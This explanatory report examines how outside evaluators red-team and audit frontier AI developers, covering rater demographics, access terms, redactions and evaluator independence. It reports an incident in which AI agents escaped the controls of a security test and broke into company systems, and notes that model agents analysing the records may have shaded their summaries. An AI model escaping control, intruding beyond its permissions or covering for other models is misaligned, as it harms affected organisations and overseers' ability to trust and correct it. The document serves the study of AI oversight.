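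To test the first possibility, the researchers assigned about half of the attacks on each demographic group to members of that group and the rest to other people. Members got the model to break the specific rule they were given in 26% of conversations, and non-members in 29%. Members got it to break at least one rule of any kind in 41% of conversations, and non-members in 35%. Both differences could easily be due to chance, so the results are little evidence that people are better at provoking hatred against their own group.

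Group membership mattered more for judging the answers. Raters who belonged to the group under attack thought the model had broken a rule in 45% of conversations, while other raters thought so in 39%. (One passage of the paper gives the second figure as 30%, but its tables put it at 38% or 39%.) The gap was clearest for hate speech, at 50% compared with about 41%. For stereotypes, the rates were 44% and 41%, a difference that could be due to chance.

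If a developer used only raters from outside the group to review 1,000 conversations like these, they would flag about 390. Members would flag about 450. The developer would miss at least 60 conversations that members consider harmful, and probably more, because the two sets of raters noticed different things. Members more often objected to indirect references and supposedly positive stereotypes, while non-members more often objected when a user said something offensive and the model failed to disagree.

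More flags don't necessarily mean greater accuracy. Weidinger and colleagues argue that members of a group have the better claim to say what is offensive about it, which seems reasonable, but members can also disagree with each other. Agreement among all the raters was 0.50, on a scale where 0 is what chance would produce and 1 is perfect. The study handled large disagreements sensibly, by showing both raters' written reasons to an arbiter, who usually accepted part of each argument instead of picking a side.

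The result probably applies best to harms that people define differently, such as hate speech. *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* separates these from harms that nearly everybody recognises, such as leaking private data. It found that 69 of 104 research papers on attacking AI models dealt only with the first kind, and 19 only with the second. A rater's background can easily affect whether they find a story hateful, but it matters much less when they judge whether a model has revealed somebody's password.

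### Expertise and opinions

Expertise ought to matter most when a layperson can't tell whether an answer is dangerous. OpenAI had scientists help assess the biology protocols that its o1 models wrote, because someone without laboratory experience can't easily distinguish a protocol that would work from one that only sounds right. Ahmad and colleagues expect this problem to grow as more capable models give answers that fewer people are qualified to judge.

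This is a good argument, but it doesn't measure how many more faults experts find. In the DeepMind study, medical professionals reviewed medical conversations and fact-checkers reviewed claims about public affairs, but no laypeople reviewed the same conversations for comparison. The closest evidence is from grant reviewing, where only evaluators with expertise in a proposal's exact subject predicted its success.

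None of these figures measures viewpoint diversity. Two Black women may disagree about whether a joke is hateful, and even more about whether a company should release a model that produces it. The DeepMind study recorded its participants' religion (about 44% were Christian and 18% atheist or agnostic), but it compared members and non-members only for groups defined by gender and ethnicity. Ahmad and colleagues want testers with varied worldviews, yet the characteristics they list for choosing a team are profession, education, gender, age, location and language.

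A developer could cheaply test whether testers' opinions affect what they find. It could recruit one group who think AI companies are reckless and another who think they are too cautious, with similar demographics and expertise, and have both attack the same model for ten hours. An arbiter could then count the real faults in each report without knowing who wrote it. The two groups might find the same security holes but disagree about whether the model's political answers are biased, or whether its refusal to help with a risky experiment is a fault.

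Reviewers' opinions probably matter more when they are judging whether a developer's whole safety case is sound. People who join an organisation like METR presumably take the dangers of AI seriously, as do the safety staff whose work they review. That makes them motivated critics, but they and the staff might also share assumptions that a sceptic would question.

### Pay, strain and secrecy

Testers produced the 8,360 conversations in 1,614 hours, about five an hour, and judging them took another 1,622 hours. Testers were paid for their time, at no less than the local living wage, so that nobody had a reason to rush. Paying for each successful attack would have encouraged them to repeat whatever worked, as bug bounties do when they pay well for easy flaws.

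*Red-Teaming for Generative AI* examined six exercises and found that developers usually disclosed the costs of crowdworkers but not those of specialists. None gave the full cost. Cost figures would help a university or charity work out whether it could afford to run its own test, and they seem much safer to publish than the attacks.

Ahmad and colleagues point out that expert testers often have their own research or business interests, and that seeing a model early can give them an unfair advantage over competitors. A tester who values that advantage has a reason to stay on good terms with the developer, even if the work is unpaid.

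Testers have to think like attackers and read harmful material. Ahmad and colleagues say this can lower testers' productivity or cause psychological harm, especially to people from marginalised groups, and they recommend mental health support, fair pay and informed consent. In the DeepMind study, participants had time to rest and could opt out.

Trying to make a chatbot insult people like oneself is especially unpleasant. Since members of the targeted group weren't clearly better at provoking insults, developers have little reason to ask them to try. Their judgement of the chatbot's answers is more valuable. Judging still exposes them to the material but doesn't require them to invent it.

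Some secrecy is reasonable because a published attack can help criminals. Only three of the six exercises released specific examples of what had gone wrong. Withholding the details of a single attack may not matter much to the public as long as the developer fixes the fault. Secrecy is a bigger problem when an outsider assesses whether a developer is handling its risks well, because readers then need enough evidence to decide whether to believe the assessment.

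### From testing models to reviewing companies

Third-party evaluation of advanced models began fairly informally. METR started as a team within the Alignment Research Center, which tested an early version of GPT-4. *Clarifying METR's auditing role* quotes the team's warning that reliably judging GPT-4 would require experiments on the version OpenAI launched. It describes METR's work with Anthropic, OpenAI and others as informal pilots, for which the companies gave METR computing credits and some private access.

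Access then improved. According to OpenAI's answers in the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Survey Responses* (2025), outside assessors of its o3 model received both early versions and the final launch candidates. The assessors included METR, Apollo Research, Pattern Labs, and the British and American governments' AI safety institutes. OpenAI's *Strengthening safety with external testing* reports that outsiders examined GPT-5 in areas such as deception, offensive hacking and how long it could work by itself.

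By 2026 METR was also reviewing developers' own arguments that their systems were safe. To check part of Anthropic's February risk report, it read a draft of Anthropic's internal review and five passages that the company had removed from the report's public version, according to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026). Anthropic also answered more than two dozen of METR's questions.

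Around the same time, several developers gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including their unedited reasoning. In its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), METR explains that it wrote each developer a private report, and the developers then approved which non-public information it could disclose. The developers could therefore limit the evidence METR published, even though METR wrote the conclusions.

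### Six days at OpenAI

The Hugging Face incident tested whether this kind of arrangement could work after a serious failure. OpenAI acknowledges in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) that in July 2026 its models escaped the controls on an internal security test and broke into parts of OpenAI's own systems and Hugging Face's. OpenAI invited METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, to examine what the models had done.

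METR and Redwood Research carried out one joint investigation, so their reports don't count as independent confirmation of each other. Redwood's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) is its copy of the document that METR published. The investigators were Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood.

METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) is unusually clear about its terms with OpenAI. METR took no payment but used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models. OpenAI set the period under review, 26 June to 13 July. The two sides agreed on seven questions, including one OpenAI had asked to add, and excluded how well OpenAI's safeguards worked, what had happened in earlier training, and whether the company's planned fixes were good enough.

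The investigators originally had two days on site. They reported gaps in their data, and OpenAI invited them back twice, for six days in total. They could then read about 1,300 records of individual AI agents' work, up from about 285. Some of their early beliefs turned out to be wrong, and they expanded and revised the report substantially. A commissioner who had held them to two days would have received a worse report and could not easily have known it was worse.

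The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports METR's view that a thorough investigation should let outsiders run every model involved, read complete records, interview staff and search the training data for similar behaviour. At OpenAI, the investigators got most of the records and spoke to nine researchers in some depth. They couldn't run the main model, which OpenAI had locked away after the incident, and their remit didn't cover how the behaviour arose in training.

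They also had too much to read. Most of the 1,300 records were extremely long, so they relied heavily on AI agents to analyse the records. These agents were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models involved in the attack. METR noticed the agents making mistakes and often taking a generous view of the behaviour in the records. It didn't catch them lying but admitted that it might not have noticed if they had.

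This is a new version of an old problem with insiders. An OpenAI model was summarising the evidence about OpenAI's models, and the human investigators could check only part of its work. A model from a different developer could have reviewed a random sample, though OpenAI might not have wanted to send its secrets to a competitor.

OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the report except an outline of its scope and terms. METR's private version contained more than 100 quotations from the models' reasoning, and OpenAI allowed 30 in the public one. METR could state at the top of the report whether OpenAI had cut anything important without acknowledgement, and it said OpenAI hadn't. That statement is valuable because readers can't inspect the cuts.

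More worryingly, METR admits in a footnote that its work depends on good relationships with companies, and that it knew a damaging report might discourage developers from inviting outsiders in after future incidents. These concerns affected some of its decisions about drafting, editing and redactions, though it stands by its main claims. The report is unflattering, since it describes about 700 agents joining an attack, but readers can't know how it would have differed if METR hadn't needed companies to invite it back.

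A commenter on the LessWrong version of *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior* criticized OpenAI for imposing very restrictive terms and then taking credit for an independent investigation. The commenter wanted developers to give a neutral body the kind of access the National Transportation Safety Board has after an American plane crash, and thought Congress or another legislature should consider requiring this after serious incidents if developers wouldn't do it voluntarily.

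### The pledges to embed evaluators

In September 2026 Anthropic's Dario Amodei pledged to place independent evaluators inside his company, and Sam Altman said OpenAI would do the same. Later that month both companies joined the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, in which developers promised to work with independent outside auditors or evaluators. The accord is voluntary, and CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) reports that the signing did not settle how evaluators should be funded, what access they would get or whom they would report to.

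Anthropic named Accenture, a consulting firm, as its first embedded evaluator. According to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*, Anthropic will pay for the work directly, and the two companies have run a joint business group under a partnership announced in December 2025. The article also mentions an open letter in which several evaluators said that nobody embedded in a developer should do other major business with it.

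Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) similarly says that evaluators shouldn't own shares in the developer or depend on it financially or operationally. Accenture is large enough that it might not depend on Anthropic. But their joint business will presumably do better if customers think Anthropic's models are safe, so Accenture still has a reason to prefer favorable results.

METR is a more convincing choice. On 15 October Anthropic announced that six METR employees had office space, company computers and roughly the same access as its own risk assessment teams. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that customer data, legally privileged material and the models' architecture remained off limits. Anthropic says it can't veto METR's findings. It can require narrow redactions, which METR can challenge publicly without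 revealing the removed text.

Reuters had reported earlier that week that both Anthropic and OpenAI wanted considerable control over what evaluators published, because they feared losing trade secrets. One source said that Anthropic had since become more flexible. The fear is reasonable, but some trade secrets are also evidence about risk. The researchers OpenAI fired had worried about designs that would make a model's reasoning harder to read. METR can test whether it can follow the reasoning of Anthropic's current models, but without knowing the architecture, it may have more trouble predicting whether the next design will make that reasoning less readable.

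Anthropic's other evaluators have fewer rights. Those in the lowest of its three tiers carry out narrow reviews and need the company's approval to publish. The biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio is in this tier and is reviewing one chapter of Anthropic's August risk report. Anthropic says it will then consider giving SecureBio more access and more freedom to publish. That's a natural way to build trust, but it also gives SecureBio a reason to avoid upsetting Anthropic during the review.

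OpenAI announced agreements with four evaluators on 16 November. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, considers them credible organisations with valuable projects, but says the arrangement falls short of Altman's promise of employee-level access. OpenAI gives each evaluator the internal resources needed for its assessment. METR, for example, is looking for bad behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, a stage of training in which a model learns from rewards. It can set its own priorities within that run.

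Apollo Research is sending six people to OpenAI for four months to assess whether OpenAI's models could secretly work against the company, and whether its safeguards would detect this. Apollo plans to publish two reports. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including evidence for Apollo's conclusions, but it can't ask for cuts simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can explain how the cuts affect what readers can check.

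One condition is that Apollo can't publish what it learns from conversations with OpenAI employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it some other way. This protects OpenAI from rumours, and Apollo can report that the company refused to confirm something. But some important facts, such as who ignored a warning and why, may exist only in employees' memories. METR had asked developers in October to allow private interviews with staff, which could help if employees trust that the interviews are private.

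The fourth evaluator OpenAI chose, besides Transluce, is Goodfire, a company that studies what happens inside AI models. Its findings are mainly for OpenAI's researchers, though it will publish some of them. Mowshowitz thinks this looks a lot like contract work. He also cites a report in The Information that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down. Refusing that much money suggests some independence, but the public should still treat Goodfire more as a helper than as an auditor.

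The main arrangements differ most in who has the last word:

| Evaluator | Access | Control over publication |
|---|---|---|
| METR and Redwood at OpenAI, July–August 2026 | Six days on site, large sets of records, but not the main model | OpenAI could remove any non-public information except an outline of the scope and terms |
| METR at Anthropic, from October | Six staff, with roughly the access of Anthropic's risk assessment teams | Anthropic can require narrow redactions, and METR can dispute them publicly |
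| SecureBio at Anthropic | One chapter of a risk report | SecureBio needs Anthropic's approval |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI, agreed in November | Six staff for four months, with selected models, data and records | OpenAI can request cuts to protect secrets, but not to hide a bad result |

These are mostly promises about reports that nobody has published yet. A developer could keep every one of them and still choose a narrow question, or disclose so little evidence that readers have to take the evaluator's word for the answer.

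### Independent of the money, but not of the access

METR doesn't seem to need the developers' money. It announced in August 2026 that it had raised around $71 million in commitments in six months. The free computing it used at OpenAI was worth $400,000, less than 1% of that amount, so METR could have paid for it itself.

METR couldn't have bought the rest of what OpenAI provided. The company let METR use its model ten times faster, switched off filters that were blocking the analysis, and handed over private records. The problem therefore differs from the one in Gujarat, where each factory chose and paid its own pollution auditor. An AI developer can influence an evaluator it doesn't pay, because it can decide not to invite them again.

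Even an evaluator that cares only about safety, and not about money, could decide not to publish a serious problem it has found. Suppose, using invented numbers, that each assessment leads a developer to fix four serious problems. The evaluator has found a fifth, embarrassing one, which the developer won't fix unless the public hears about it. The evaluator has a 90% chance of being invited back if it leaves the problem out, and a 60% chance if it publishes it. Leaving it out means one fewer fix now but an average of 1.2 more fixes later (0.3 × 4).

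The calculation leaves out the damage to readers, who will trust the developer more than they should. If they suspect that evaluators do this, they will also stop believing favourable reports, even honest ones. Hiding a problem that might cause a disaster would be clearly wrong. But evaluators may face many smaller choices about wording and emphasis, and METR's footnote suggests that future access can affect those.

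Developers could remove much of this pressure by agreeing to several assessments in advance. If the evaluator in the example has a contract for the next two years, it won't lose an invitation during that time by writing an embarrassing report. The developer would have to guarantee good access too, since it could otherwise punish the evaluator by answering its questions slowly. The pressure would return near the end of the contract unless somebody other than the developer decided on the renewal.

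A stronger remedy would be to have an outside body choose the evaluators. Reuters notes that experts are concerned about evaluators' independence because Anthropic and OpenAI select their own, and the White House accord didn't change that. A shared panel could assign each developer a qualified evaluator and pay for the evaluation from a common fund. Developers could object to an evaluator for a stated reason, such as a conflict of interest, but couldn't keep objecting until they got the one they wanted.

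The panel would need to check evaluators' security as well as their independence. METR disclosed two security incidents in 2026. Attackers stole a key for using public AI models in one and probed METR's systems in the other, though METR believes no sensitive information leaked. An organisation that holds several developers' secrets is an obvious target, so developers have a legitimate reason to be careful about who gets access.

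The law could go further by requiring access after a serious incident, as the LessWrong commenter suggested. METR's experience gives one reason for caution. OpenAI's researchers were helpful, and the company volunteered more data when the first set proved inadequate, whereas people who are forced to cooperate may answer only the exact question they are asked. Still, a developer could offer more than the law required, and investigators would no longer have to worry that an honest report might keep them out of the next investigation.
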